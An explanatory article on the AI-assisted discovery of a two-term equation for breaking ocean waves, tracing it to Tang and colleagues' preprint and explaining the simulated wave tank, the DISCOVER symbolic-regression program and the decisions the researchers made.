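# The equation for breaking ocean waves found with AI: the University of Manchester result of March 2026

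## What was announced, and why are breaking waves hard to describe?

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Manchester announced a new equation for breaking ocean waves, which they had found with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). It is a short formula that uses the shape of the water's surface at one moment to calculate how fast the water level is rising or falling at each point along a breaking wave, and so where the surface will be a moment later. Physicists have long had a formula of this kind for waves that do not break, but it stops working once a crest topples over and mixes with air. To follow a wave through that stage, they have had to either add corrections with fitted numbers or simulate the whole flow of air and water, which takes a lot of computing power.

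Symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of data rather than only adjusting the numbers in a given formula, produced the new equation. The data came from simulated waves, and the announcement called the simulation a "digital twin" of the ocean, meaning a computer model of a real system. The equation has only two terms. Both depend on the slope of the surface, and neither contains the speed of the water, which appears in every term of the older formula.

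Breaking takes energy out of waves and causes some of the heaviest loads on ships and offshore structures. It also "is what puts air into the ocean", as the ocean engineer Themis Sapsis explained in MIT's *Engineers use artificial intelligence to capture the complexity of breaking waves* (2022). Over a whole ocean, this affects how much carbon dioxide the water can absorb, enough to matter for climate prediction.

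### The announcement and the people behind the work

Searches found neither the text of Manchester's announcement nor a journal article behind it. The fullest account found was *Discovering Boundary Equations for Wave Breaking using Machine Learning* by Tang, Chen and colleagues, a December 2024 preprint (a paper posted before journal review). The following description of the equation is based on that preprint.

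The announcement appears to concern the same work as the preprint. This is a strong inference, because the subject and method match and the preprint's lead author, Tianning (Tim) Tang, has since moved to Manchester, where he is Lecturer in Fluids Simulation and Digital Twins, according to the university's staff profile. The main reason for caution is that Tang also co-authored another paper on a machine-found equation for breaking waves, this time with a Manchester affiliation. Times Higher Education names Hao Xu of the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, China, as that paper's first author. Xu's equation contains a third-order spatial derivative, which measures how the curvature of the surface changes along the wave; the preprint's equation has no such term. The preprint is the likelier basis for a Manchester announcement because Tang led it, while he was one of several co-authors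 on Xu's paper. A journal version could still differ from the preprint in the coefficients or the tests.

The work began at the University of Oxford, whose *Tianning Tang* page describes a project on wave breaking and machine learning with Thomas Adcock, an Oxford engineer, as principal investigator. The project's first aim was a new definition of when breaking starts. Its more ambitious aim was to find out whether a machine could discover a formula for what happens afterwards. Tang had a version of the equation by 28 November 2023, the date on slides in the same file as a later talk, Tang (2025), *What makes a wave break?*.

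In April 2024 Tang, Yuntian Chen, Paul Taylor and Adcock presented the result at the European Geosciences Union's meeting in Vienna. Their conference abstract, *Discovering equations that govern wave breaking evolution using scientific machine learning* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), already makes the two main claims, that a new surface equation can be used to calculate how a wave evolves as it breaks, and that in deep-water breakers the motion of the surface decouples from the velocities of the water. The preprint followed in December with the same claims, six more authors and a comparison with waves in a laboratory flume. Tang joined Manchester in 2025 and has been a visiting academic at Oxford since April of that year. Slides from a talk on 30 June 2025 list Tang as a lecturer at Manchester and a Schmidt AI in Science Fellow at Oxford, and still present the model as "Preliminary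 Results". The Manchester announcement came nine months later.

None of the preprint's ten authors gave a Manchester address. Four were at Oxford (Tang, Adcock, Wouter Mostert and Mark McAllister) and two at Imperial College London (Rui Cao and Adrian Callaghan), whose flume supplied the laboratory waves. Chen, who is joint corresponding author with Tang, was at the Eastern Institute for Advanced Study in Ningbo. The others were Taylor at the University of Western Australia, Bing Tai at Jiangsu University of Science and Technology and Yuxiang Ma at Dalian University of Technology. "Manchester's equation" is therefore shorthand for the work of a team in Britain, China and Australia whose leader moved to Manchester after the preprint appeared.

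### Waves, wave groups and breakers

A wave's shape travels much faster than the water itself. A cork on a passing swell rises and drifts forward with the crest, sinks and drifts back with the trough, and ends up close to where it began. The surface elevation, η (eta), is the height of the water surface above its still level at a given place and time. Its rate of change in time, η_t, is how fast the level rises or falls at a fixed point. Its rate of change along the direction of travel, η_x, is the slope of the surface.

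Steepness is a wave's amplitude (the height of its crest above the still level) multiplied by its wavenumber, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. For gentle waves, it is also the ratio of the water's speed at the crest to the speed of the crest itself. In the simplest theory, water at the crest of a wave with amplitude a moves forward at aω, where ω is 2π divided by the period, and the crest moves at ω/k, where k is the wavenumber. Dividing the first speed by the second gives ak, the steepness (own working). So in a wave of steepness 0.1, the water at the crest moves at a tenth of the crest's speed. As the wave grows steeper, the water's speed gets closer to the crest's, and breaking begins, roughly speaking, when water at the top starts to move faster than the crest.

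That happens well before the steepness reaches 1, because real crests become sharper, and the water in them moves faster, than the simplest theory predicts. In theory, the highest steady wave possible in deep water has a trough-to-crest height of about 0.14 wavelengths, or a steepness of about 0.44 (own working). "Deep" here means deeper than about half a wavelength, so that the sea bed has almost no influence on the wave.

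Waves in the open sea are seldom steady, though, because waves of different lengths travel at different speeds in deep water, an effect called dispersion. The crests of a wave move at g/ω, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the wave's angular frequency, so waves that oscillate more slowly travel faster. A wave with a period of ten seconds is about 156 metres long and its crests move at 15.6 metres per second. One with a period of five seconds is 39 metres long and moves at half that speed (own working). Long waves keep overtaking short ones, and sometimes several crests meet and add up to a wave much steeper than any of them alone.

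Engineers use the same effect to make a wave break at a chosen point. They produce a wave group, a short train of waves whose components are timed to add up there, with the slower, shorter waves leaving first and the faster, longer ones catching up. Tang and colleagues used groups of this kind for their simulated breakers, with nominal steepnesses between 0.17 and 0.25, well below 0.44. Nominal steepness is the amplitude the components would reach if they simply added together, multiplied by the wavenumber at which the group carries the most energy. It leaves out the sharpening of the crest just before it breaks, so it understates how steep the water becomes locally.

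How steep waves can get before breaking also depends on their direction. The University of Manchester's *Ocean waves grow way beyond known limits new research finds* (2024) describes a study in *Nature* by a team that included Samuel Draycott of Manchester and McAllister, who co-wrote the preprint. The study found that waves meeting from different directions could become twice as steep before breaking as waves that all travel the same way. No single steepness limit therefore applies to every sea, and the new equation came from waves that all travel in one direction.

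Waves also break in different ways. In a spilling breaker, the crest gives way near its top and foaming water slides down the front of the wave. In a plunging breaker, the crest shoots forward as a jet, curls over and lands on the water ahead, enclosing a pocket of air. Plunging breakers are the familiar surfing waves, and they often form where a rising sea bed slows the wave and steepens its front. The preprint deals mostly with spilling breakers in deep water. In their April 2024 abstract, Tang and colleagues wrote that the model "can be easily extended" to more complex breaking. But by December they warned against using the equation directly for waves that break because the water is shallow, and expected it to need extra terms for waves that spread in several directions.

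### The rule for a surface that stays whole

The older formula follows from a single idea, that water at the surface stays at the surface. Take a speck of water there, and let X(t) be its horizontal position and Z(t) its height at time t. For as long as it stays on the surface, its height must equal the surface elevation at the place where it is:

Z(t) = η(X(t), t)

Both sides must therefore change at the same rate. The left side changes at the speck's vertical speed, w. The right side changes for two reasons. The level at any fixed place is going up or down at the rate η_t. Meanwhile the speck is moving sideways at its horizontal speed, u, into places where the level is different, and this contributes u multiplied by the slope. Setting the two sides equal gives w = η_t + u η_x, or, with the terms rearranged,

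η_t = −u η_x + w

This is the kinematic boundary condition. It is "kinematic" because it concerns motion but not forces, and a "boundary" condition because it applies at the edge of the water.

The term w covers vertical movement, since the surface rises when the water there rises. The term −u η_x covers the sideways movement of a slope. If the surface drops by 0.2 metres for every metre in the direction of travel, and the water moves forward at one metre per second without rising, a gauge on a post will still record the level going up by 0.2 metres per second, because higher water is moving in from behind (own working).

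In a gentle wave, this sideways contribution, the product of horizontal speed and slope, is small. For a deep-water wave with a period of two seconds and an amplitude of ten centimetres, simple theory gives a vertical speed of up to 31 centimetres per second, while the sideways contribution never exceeds about 1.6 centimetres per second (own working). Its size relative to the vertical speed grows in proportion to the wave's steepness, so it remains a minor correction for most of a wave's life and becomes significant only near breaking, when it is also hardest to calculate.

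The kinematic boundary condition is not enough on its own to predict a wave, because it takes the velocities u and w as given. For waves that do not break, potential-flow theory supplies them. The theory assumes that water has no friction or swirl, in which case the motion at the surface determines the motion everywhere below it. A second condition sets the pressure at the surface equal to that of the air and governs how the velocities change. With both conditions, a computer can follow the wave by tracking only the surface. Tang and colleagues looked for a replacement for the kinematic condition and left the pressure condition unchanged.

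The kinematic boundary condition needs no correction for unbroken waves. When Tang compared its two sides for such waves, they differed by less than one per cent. The derivation involves no forces or fitted numbers, so it may seem odd that breaking could make it inaccurate.

### What goes wrong when the crest turns over

Breaking waves are hard to describe with η(x, t) because it gives each position only one water level at each moment. As a crest leans forward, its front steepens, and when the front is vertical the slope η_x is infinite. The crest then hangs over the water ahead, and a vertical line through the overhang meets the surface three times: at the top of the jet, at the underside of the jet and at the water below. Each of these heights has its own slope and velocities, but the formula allows only one height at each position.

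One way around this is to follow specks of water instead of watching fixed places. Fluid dynamicists call this the Lagrangian method, and watching fixed places the Eulerian one. Overhangs then cause no difficulty, because every speck has its own position whatever lies above or below it. But this works only until the jet hits the water in front. Two stretches of surface then press together and become part of the interior, so specks that were on the surface no longer are, and the idea behind the derivation is no longer true for them. According to Tang and colleagues' abstract, this is also when equations of the potential-flow type eventually become unstable.

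Many wave models used by engineers keep a single water height at each position throughout breaking. They treat this height as an effective surface that stands in for the jets, foam and bubbles. Tang and colleagues defined theirs as the highest point of the water at each position, which is one of several possible choices. Such a surface is convenient to compute with, but it no longer consists of the same water from one moment to the next, so it is not guaranteed to obey the kinematic boundary condition.

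Suppose a gauge on a post records only the highest water surface. The water at the post stands five centimetres above the still level when the tip of a jet passes over it at a height of 25 centimetres. The recorded level jumps by 20 centimetres at once (own working), although neither the old surface nor the new one was moving at anything like the speed this implies. The jet came in from the side, above an air gap. A model that tracks only the height of the top surface also counts the air in that gap as water, so the volume below the effective surface increases although no water has entered.

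Tang and colleagues describe this physically as a flow of mass, possibly air drawn into the wave, across the effective boundary between air and water. The kinematic boundary condition forbids such a flow. At the real interface, surface water still moves with the surface for as long as that piece of the interface survives. The machine-found replacement, called here the breaking equation, is a rule for a simplified surface to which the exact rule no longer applies, so it does not overturn a law of fluid mechanics. A different simplified surface could well lead to a different equation.

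In Tang's simulated breakers, the two sides of the kinematic boundary condition are unequal only in one patch of space and time, around the overturning crest and the cavity of air beneath it. This patch is the breaking region, where the condition no longer matches the recorded motion of the surface. The old formula can still be used outside it.

Before this work, modellers usually handled breaking by adding a term to the potential-flow equations that drains energy from the wave or smooths its surface. They chose the term's mathematical form in advance, then adjusted its coefficients until the results resembled measurements. A few groups have used machine learning for the same purpose. Tang and colleagues say these machine-learning models perform reasonably well but contain many tuned parameters, and that researchers have learned very little from them about why waves break as they do.

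### The price of computing everything

Computing the motion of all the water and all the air avoids the problem of describing the surface. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how each small parcel of fluid speeds up or slows down under pressure, gravity and friction, with surface tension acting where air and water meet. A volume-of-fluid simulation solves these equations on a grid and tracks the fraction of each cell that is water, which is one inside the water, zero in the air and something in between at the surface. An overhanging jet, a trapped bubble or a flying drop is then a pattern of full and empty cells, and no one has to choose among three surface heights where the wave overhangs.

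Simulating breaking waves takes a lot of computation because the features involved vary so much in size. The waves in the preprint are metres long, in a simulated tank of 66 metres, but the jets and bubbles that form as they break are tiny by comparison. The finest grid cells are about one millimetre across, and covering a square 66 metres on a side with them would take more than four billion (own working). The program reduces this number by using the finest cells only along the surface and where the flow changes quickly, and coarser ones elsewhere. Small cells also add computation because the program must use very short time steps to keep the calculation stable.

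Even with these savings, Tang says that simulating one two-dimensional breaking wave (a vertical slice through a wave whose crest is the same all the way along) takes about three days on a computer cluster, and a three-dimensional wave takes about three weeks. Each simulation in the preprint covers ten seconds of motion, or five to six wave periods. The team ran 225 of them to build its collection of breaking waves. At three days each, running them one after another would take 675 days (own working). Researchers can do this once to produce data, but it is too slow for an engineer who wants to know how a wind-turbine foundation will fare in thousands of different storm waves.

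A surface equation needs far less computation. Tang's slides give about 500,000 grid nodes (points where the computer does calculations) for the full flow and fewer than 1,000 for the surface alone, at least a 500-fold reduction (own calculation). One of Tang's aims is for the finished model to run in two minutes on a desktop computer, compared with 3,250 core hours on a supercomputer (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour).

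Those two figures are not yet directly comparable. The breaking equation needs no water velocities, but the kinematic boundary condition does, and it still applies everywhere outside the breaking region. In the preprint's combined model, Tang and colleagues took those velocities directly from the volume-of-fluid simulations and also used simulated velocities to decide where the breaking region lay. A model that fully replaced the simulations would need another way to get the velocities and locate the breaking region.

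## What was the simulated ocean that the AI learned from?

The simulated ocean was a computer simulation of a long tank of water. Tang and colleagues designed 45 wave groups that would break in the tank and simulated each group five times from slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 225 runs. They recorded the water's surface in every run, then merged the five records for each group into one. They used these merged records to search for the breaking equation.

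### Bringing a wave to the point of breaking

A full simulation of air and water takes days, but a wave stays smooth for most of its approach to breaking, and a much faster method describes it accurately during that time. Tang and colleagues therefore used the faster method first and switched to the full simulation shortly before the wave broke.

They began by choosing how much of each wavelength a group should contain. The amounts follow a bell curve:

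S(k) = exp[−(k − k_p)² / (2k_w²)]

Here k is the wavenumber, k_p is the wavenumber at the peak of the curve and k_w sets the curve's width. A narrow curve gives a long train of nearly identical waves, and a wide one gives a short burst with one dominant crest. The team added the components as cosines, timed so that their crests would all coincide at one place 20 peak periods after the start. For these waves that is 20 to 40 seconds (own working).

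Real waves have sharper crests and flatter troughs than a plain sum of cosines. A simulation that starts from the plain sum therefore produces small stray waves as the water adjusts, and these spread through the tank. To suppress them, the team added second-order corrections, terms that grow with the square of the amplitude.

A potential-flow program then simulated the wave group until it was close to breaking. At that point, the team copied the surface shape and water velocities into the full simulation, using more than 20,000 frequency components so that little would be lost in the transfer.

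The preprint gives the width k_w as 0.0046 to 0.00575 per metre, which cannot be right for waves in this tank. At that width, each wave group would be hundreds of metres long (own working), but the tank is only 66 metres long. The values would suit ocean waves more than a hundred metres long, so the team may have quoted full-scale figures for scaled-down waves. Anyone repeating the simulations would need the correct values.

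### Ten seconds in the tank

Tang and colleagues ran the full simulation with Basilisk, a code library that solves the equations of fluid flow on a grid that adjusts to the flow. Basilisk starts with large square cells and divides a cell into four wherever it needs more detail. They allowed up to sixteen halvings of the tank's length, so the finest cells were about a millimetre across. Making the grid finer still, or allowing longer time steps, changed the heights and velocities at the surface by no more than one per cent.

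Each ten-second run simulates a two-dimensional slice of a tank 66 metres long, filled with water 5 metres deep. The wave groups have peak periods of one to two seconds and a nominal steepness of 0.17 to 0.25. In deep water, a wave with period T has a wavelength of gT²/2π, so these ranges determine the size of the waves. The table adds a ten-second ocean wave for comparison (own working).

| Peak period | Wavelength | Amplitude at steepness 0.17 | Amplitude at steepness 0.25 |
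|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6 m | 4 cm | 6 cm |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.5 m | 10 cm | 14 cm |
| 2 seconds | 6.2 m | 17 cm | 25 cm |
| 10 seconds (ocean wave) | 156 m | 4.2 m | 6.2 m |

These are laboratory waves, about the size of those in the Imperial College London flume that the team later used as a test. A ten-second ocean wave is 25 to 100 times as long. The tank is large enough for these waves. Half the longest wavelength is only 3.1 metres, so the bottom hardly affects them, and the crests of the longest waves travel about 31 metres in ten seconds, less than half the tank's length (own working).

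Small breakers can represent large ones only if friction and surface tension, which matter more in small waves, have little effect on how the waves break. The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertia to friction in the fluid, and the Bond number is the ratio of gravity to surface tension. Tang and colleagues give values of 7 million and 8,000 and, citing earlier simulations by Alessandro Iafrati, write that breaking no longer depends on either number at this scale. Those values match the shortest waves in the set, and the longer waves have higher values (own working). The argument is reasonable for the main body of the wave but weaker for bubbles and drops, whose size depends on surface tension and does not simply grow with the wave.

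The simulated tank has no wind, no current, no sloping bed and no waves arriving from the side. It is also a two-dimensional slice, so everything in it extends unchanged along the crest of the wave. A pocket of air is therefore a tunnel, and a drop is a rod. In a real breaker the tunnel soon breaks up along its length, which the simulation cannot reproduce.

### Keeping only the highest water

Basilisk outputs a map of which cells hold water and how fast the fluid in them is moving. The breaking equation instead needs a single height η at each position x and time t, which Tang and colleagues obtained by ray casting. They first reconstructed the boundary between air and water from the fraction of water in each cell. Then they drew a line straight down from above each of 16,384 positions along the tank and recorded the height at which it first met water, along with the water's horizontal and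 vertical speeds at that point.

The positions are about four millimetres apart (own working), so the data resemble readings from a tank packed with wave gauges. Where a jet hangs over the water ahead, the line stops at the top of the jet. The record therefore omits the underside of the jet, the air beneath it and the water below that air. It also omits bubbles, since they lie under the surface.

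This avoids having three heights at one position and keeps the slope finite. If the tip of a jet is 20 centimetres above the water in front of it, the recorded height falls by 20 centimetres between one position and the next, a slope of about 50 (own working). That is very steep for a water wave, and the number depends partly on the spacing of the positions. Tang and colleagues report that adding more positions brought no clear improvement.

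Ray casting, however, can record spray as the wave's surface. When a drop flies above the wave, the line from above meets the drop first, so the recorded surface jumps to the drop's height for that instant and then back.

### Five runs and a median

Drops and splashes are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can greatly change where they end up. The main body of the wave is much less sensitive. If someone repeats a breaking wave with tiny changes, the crest falls in nearly the same way each time, but the spray lands in different places. Tang and colleagues used this difference in sensitivity to separate the main body of the wave from the drops and splashes.

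The researchers ran each wave group once as designed and four more times with the starting wave 0.5 or 1 per cent larger or smaller. For an amplitude of ten centimetres, one per cent is a millimetre, about the width of the finest cell (own working). They changed the second-order corrections by twice the percentage because these depend on the square of the amplitude. When the amplitude grows by a factor of 1 + ε, the corrections grow by (1 + ε)², or roughly 1 + 2ε. They adjusted the water's motion along with its height so that the two still matched.

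They then took the median of the five runs, the middle value when the five values are in order, at each position and time. The heights below are invented to show the effect (own working, in centimetres).

| What happens at this point | −1% | −0.5% | As designed | +0.5% | +1% | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drop flies past in one run | 11.9 | 12.1 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
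| A drop in one run, a hole in another | 11.9 | 7.0 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| A splash in three runs | 11.9 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 15.3 |

A single drop raises the average by more than a centimetre but barely changes the median. The median keeps what most of the runs share, such as a splash that reaches the same spot in three of the five. More runs would separate this shared motion from chance differences more clearly, but computing power limited the team to five.

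The median also preserves sudden drops in height. The tip of a jet will be at a slightly different place in each of the five runs, so averaging them would split the drop in front of it into several smaller steps. The median keeps a single drop, at the middle of the five positions (own working). The merged wave therefore still has a steep front, although the overhang behind it was lost before the merging.

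Merging the runs also has a drawback, because the preprint's formula takes the median of each quantity separately. The height at a given point may come from one run and the water's speed from another, so the merged wave is not exactly any wave that Basilisk simulated. This hardly matters where the water is smooth, because the five runs are nearly identical there. In the breaking region they can differ a good deal, so the merging could cause some of the mismatch there between the movement of the surface and the velocity of the water. It is unlikely to cause all of it, because Tang and colleagues also found a mismatch in another group's simulations, which involved no median, though that comparison covers only the time before the jet lands.

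Both steps leave an "effective" surface that follows the bulk of the water. Tang lists "Overlooks bubbles and white cap details" among the aims of the model. Because the records omit these details, an equation derived from them cannot give the amount of air a wave traps or the spray it throws up. Tang and colleagues expect the rule for small-scale mixing of air and water to be very different.

### How much data is there?

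The merged records contain more than 300,000 data points inside the breaking region. Each point holds the surface elevation, the two water speeds, and the first and second derivatives of all three along the wave. The search program also received the peak frequency of the wave group, in both its forms, and the constants g and π. It searched for a combination of these quantities that would predict η_t, the rate at which the surface rises or falls.

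The dataset is less varied than its number of points suggests. It has about 6,700 points for each of its 45 wave groups (own calculation), and points a few millimetres apart on the same wave are nearly identical. The number of wave groups therefore matters more than the number of points when judging whether the equation holds for other waves. The team drew its training, validation and test data from this one collection.

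Tang's slides give larger totals, more than 75 breaking-wave cases and more than a million data points. The same figures appear on the slides from November 2023, a year before the preprint, so the larger set is not simply a later expansion. Tang may have also counted points outside the breaking region, which could explain the million data points but not the extra cases.

### Is it a digital twin?

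The preprint describes its data as "in silico" waves, meaning waves in a computer, and says the simulation "mimics a physical wave tank". The announcement's term "digital twin" does not appear in the preprint. It may come from Tang's job title at the University of Manchester, which includes it, but nothing found confirms this.

Engineers use the term "digital twin" for a model of a particular real object or system. The statistician Mark Girolami described digital twins as "the pairing of the physical and virtual world" in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Alan Turing Institute redesigns the finite element method (FEM)*. The University of Hull's *FloodTwin* project on flood risk around the Humber Estuary aims to build a "dynamic virtual copy of the region" that behaves like the real one in real time.

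In February 2026, the Plymouth Marine Laboratory (PML, 2026) presented a system that fits this meaning much more closely, which it described as the first operational digital twin of the ocean. For two months, robotic gliders took measurements in the western English Channel. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, fed these and satellite data into a model that made daily predictions of oxygen and chlorophyll, which help to warn of harmful algal blooms. An AI component found where the forecasts were least certain, and every 24 hours the gliders automatically received new destinations there for their next measurements. People still had to oversee the data and the machine-learning component's decisions.

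By the strict definition, the wave simulations are not a digital twin, because they represent no particular stretch of water and took in no measurements while they ran. The researchers used the laboratory waves to test the finished equation, not to correct the simulations. "Numerical wave tank" would be a more accurate name for the simulations.

"Digital twin" is still often used more loosely. PML (2023) itself applied the term to a machine-learning tool that copies the results of a conventional ocean model, so the tool is a twin of another program. Manchester's phrase fits this looser usage, but it could lead readers to think the AI learned from observations of the ocean.

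For finding a formula, a simulated tank has advantages over a twin of the sea. No set of instruments at sea could record the speed of the water every four millimetres along a breaking crest, and the sea never produces the same wave five times with changes of half a per cent. But a system like PML's can correct its forecasts when they drift from the gliders' measurements. Basilisk's waves had no such correction, so any error in how they break would have passed into the data the program used to find the equation.

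## How did the AI find the equation, and what did people do?

The program DISCOVER generated up to 150,000 candidate formulas, scored each one by how well it matched the simulated waves, and used the best to improve its next attempts. People decided what the formula should predict, which quantities it could contain and which data to use. After the search, they corrected the units, recalculated the coefficients and worked out what the result meant.

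### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression tries sums, products and ratios of the measured quantities until it finds a formula that fits. In ordinary regression, someone chooses the form of the equation first, such as the straight line y = ax + b, and the method only finds the best values for a and b.

In talks, Tang introduces the idea with the example of Johannes Kepler, who found the laws of planetary motion in tables of observations. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes 11.9 years to go round it. A program given such figures for several planets might first test whether the period is proportional to the distance, which would give 5.2 years for Jupiter, and then whether it is proportional to the square of the distance, which would give 27 years. Under Kepler's law, the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance, which gives 11.9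 years (own working).

Some programs of this kind select the few terms that fit the data from a fixed list written by a person. This is fast, but it can never produce a term missing from the list. Other programs imitate evolution by randomly changing a pool of formulas, swapping pieces between them and keeping the ones that fit best. They can produce terms that nobody listed, but the search depends heavily on chance.

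*DISCOVER* (Du, Chen and Zhang, 2022) replaced the random changes with a neural network that learns from earlier attempts. The wave preprint, which Chen co-wrote, cites the journal version (Du, Chen and Zhang, 2024, in *Physical Review Research*). In tests on four known equations, DISCOVER took on average about 40 per cent as long as an evolutionary program. It was slower on a fifth, for which the researchers had given the evolutionary program one of the terms in advance. Among newer methods, *Discovering Symbolic Partial Differential Equation by Abductive Learning* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) adds a set of logical rules to the search.

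### Writing a formula as a tree

DISCOVER stores each formula as a binary tree, a diagram in which every operation has at most two branches. For example, the tree for −u η_x + w, the right-hand side of the kinematic boundary condition, has a plus sign at the top. Its left branch leads to a multiplication sign, whose two branches end in u and η_x. Its right branch ends in w. The minus sign is not in the tree because the program works out the coefficients later, and these can be negative.

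Reading the tree from the top, and finishing each left branch before starting the right one, gives the sequence + × u η_x w. Each symbol has a fixed number of branches, so only one tree matches this sequence. The program therefore only has to write a string of symbols to produce a formula.

A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, does this one symbol at a time. At each step it gives every available symbol a probability, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The network's main inputs are the symbol directly above the empty position (the "parent") and the symbol on the neighbouring branch (the "sibling"), if there is one yet. The table follows the example (own working).

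| Step | Parent | Sibling | Symbol drawn | Sequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | + | + |
| 2 | + | none | × | + × |
| 3 | × | none | u | + × u |
| 4 | × | u | η_x | + × u η_x |
| 5 | + | × | w | + × u η_x w |

After the fifth symbol, no branch is empty, so the formula is complete. A different draw at any step would have produced a different formula. Before each draw, the program lowers the probability of symbols that would break its rules, for example by making the sequence too long. The standard settings allow fewer than 64 symbols and no more than six terms.

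### Coefficients, scores and learning

DISCOVER next cuts the tree at the plus sign, which leaves two terms, u η_x and w. It calculates both at every data point and finds the coefficients a and b that make

Σ (η_t − a u η_x − b w)²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the points. It then deletes any term with a negligible coefficient. This step is called sparse regression because it leaves only a few terms.

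Regression supplies the numbers, so the network only has to find the equation's form. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the true equation contained y³, while the candidate contained (y + y)³, which equals 8y³. A coefficient of 0.125 made the candidate correct.

The program then gives the formula a score, or reward:

R = (1 − 0.01n − 0.0001d) / (1 + E)

Here n is the number of terms, d is the depth of the tree and E is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted η_t. A formula scores highly if it is accurate and short. A two-term formula with an error of 0.05 metres per second has a reward of about 0.93, and adding a third term raises the reward only if the error falls below about 0.039, a reduction of 21 per cent. How strongly the reward favours short formulas depends on the units. With the same data in centimetres per second, the third term would only have to reduce the error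 by 1.2 per cent (own working).

The rewards train the network by reinforcement learning, a method that makes choices more likely when they have led to good results. In the standard settings, DISCOVER generates 500 formulas and keeps the best ten, or 2 per cent. It then adjusts the network to make the choices behind those ten more likely, with larger adjustments for formulas further above the cut-off. If + × u η_x w is among them, the network becomes more likely to put a multiplication sign under a plus sign, and η_x beside u. The other 490 formulas do not contribute to this adjustment, because the aim is to find one excellent formula rather than to improve the average. A separate adjustment encourages variety, so that the network does not settle too early on one kind of formula. The program then generates the next batch.

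DISCOVER keeps a list of the best formulas it has found so far, and users can choose among them by weighing accuracy against length. Tang and colleagues published only the formula they chose, so it is unclear how close the alternatives came.

### The search for the breaking equation

For the breaking waves, Tang and colleagues allowed three operators, +, × and /, and set the program to test 150,000 formulas in batches of 1,500. That makes 100 rounds of learning, and if the program used the standard 2 per cent of each batch for training, 30 formulas trained the network in each round (own calculation). They also list a "percentage for migrating" of 0.005 without explaining it. If this was the share used for training, only seven or eight formulas per batch trained the network.

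The program had thirteen inputs, including the first and second derivatives, the peak frequencies and the constants. With three operators, these can fill a tree with six end points in about 49 billion ways, although many of these are the same formula in a different order. The program tested about three formulas for every million possibilities (own working). It therefore depended on the network to guide it towards good formulas, and it could have missed a better one.

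The choice of inputs and operators also limited what the program could find. None of the three operators takes a derivative, so no formula built from these inputs could contain a derivative above second order. For example, the search could not have produced Hao Xu's equation, which has a third-order derivative.

DISCOVER's network starts untrained, works with a short list of mathematical symbols, and learns only from the scores of its own formulas. Chatbots, by contrast, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and may have picked up wave theory from it. DISCOVER gives no reasons for its results. Once the search is over, the formula can be used without the network, like any other equation.

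### A rehearsal with a known answer

Tang and colleagues first tried DISCOVER on waves that do not break, for which the kinematic boundary condition is the right answer. They used a potential-flow program to simulate wave groups of various heights, lengths and bandwidths, which gave them more than 20,000 data points. From these, DISCOVER produced

η_t = −1.043 u η_x + 0.978 w

The true coefficients are −1 and 1. DISCOVER found both correct terms and no others. The preprint gives the error on w as less than 2 per cent, but the printed coefficient is 2.2 per cent too low. Tang's slides from 2023 give −1.058 and 0.98, so the stated error may come from an earlier run.

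The coefficient of u η_x is 4.3 per cent too large, but this term is so small in gentle waves that the error hardly affects the prediction. In the earlier example of a two-second wave, it changes η_t by less than a millimetre per second (own working). Because the term is so small, gentle waves are also a poor test of its coefficient.

The rehearsal is good evidence that DISCOVER can recover the form of a surface equation from smooth data when all the right ingredients are on the list. Breaking waves are harder because their recorded surface has sudden drops, where slopes and second derivatives are difficult to calculate reliably, and because nobody knew beforehand which ingredients the equation needed.

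Du and colleagues had already found that errors in the data can greatly affect the results. When they added 1 per cent noise to the data for one known equation, the error in its coefficients rose from 0.025 per cent to about 22 per cent. DISCOVER did not find the correct form of another, more complicated equation from noisy data. The simulated waves have no instrument noise, but errors in calculating derivatives could have a similar effect.

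### What people decided

The researchers first had to decide what kind of formula to look for. Tang's 2023 slides show one option that keeps the kinematic boundary condition and adds a correction for breaking, and another that replaces the condition completely. The preprint describes a search for a replacement. The new equation's most unusual feature is the absence of the water velocities u and w, which a correction would have kept.

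The team also trained the program only on points inside the breaking region. A point counted as inside if the two sides of the kinematic boundary condition differed by more than 5 per cent of the largest value of η_t:

|−u η_x + w − η_t| > 0.05 max|η_t|

The 5 per cent margin allows for small errors in the calculated derivatives. Training only on these points made sense, because the old formula already works everywhere else. But it excluded every point where the usual combination of u and w predicts the surface well, which may have made the program less likely to keep u and w. A search over the whole wave might have produced a different formula.

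The program also ignored units during the search. It could add a length to a speed, which has no physical meaning, and still give the formula a high score. Tang and colleagues corrected this afterwards. They rescaled the terms with quantities typical of each wave group, such as its peak frequency and peak wavenumber, and ran the regression again to get the final coefficients. The result was

η_t = −(g/ω_p) η_x − (ω_p/π) B η_x

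where B is the envelope, the smooth curve that follows the local height of the crests in a wave group.

An earlier version of the equation on Tang's slides shows why the units matter. Its second term is about −1.6 B η_x, with a plain number in place of ω_p/π. Since η_t is a speed, B is a length and the slope η_x has no units, the 1.6 must be a rate per second. For a wave with peak period T_p, ω_p/π equals 2/T_p, which is 1.6 per second when the period is 1.25 seconds. Across the simulated waves, ω_p/π ranges from 2 per second for the shortest period to 1 for the longest. For a ten-second ocean wave it is 0.2, so using 1.6 would make the second term eight times too large (own working).

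The final version can therefore adjust to waves of different sizes, unlike the earlier one. The preprint does not show the formula before the units were corrected, so the source of ω_p/π is uncertain. The program could have produced it, since ω_p and π were both among its inputs. The researchers may instead have introduced ω_p, obtained a coefficient of about 0.32 from the second regression and written it as 1/π.

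People also had to work out what the equation meant. Tang and colleagues derived the first term from the standard theory of gentle waves. They explained the second by comparing it with a known effect, that taller waves travel slightly faster, but did not derive it. In the summary of a talk, Tang says that the meaning of each term can be revealed "through mathematical derivation or simulation".

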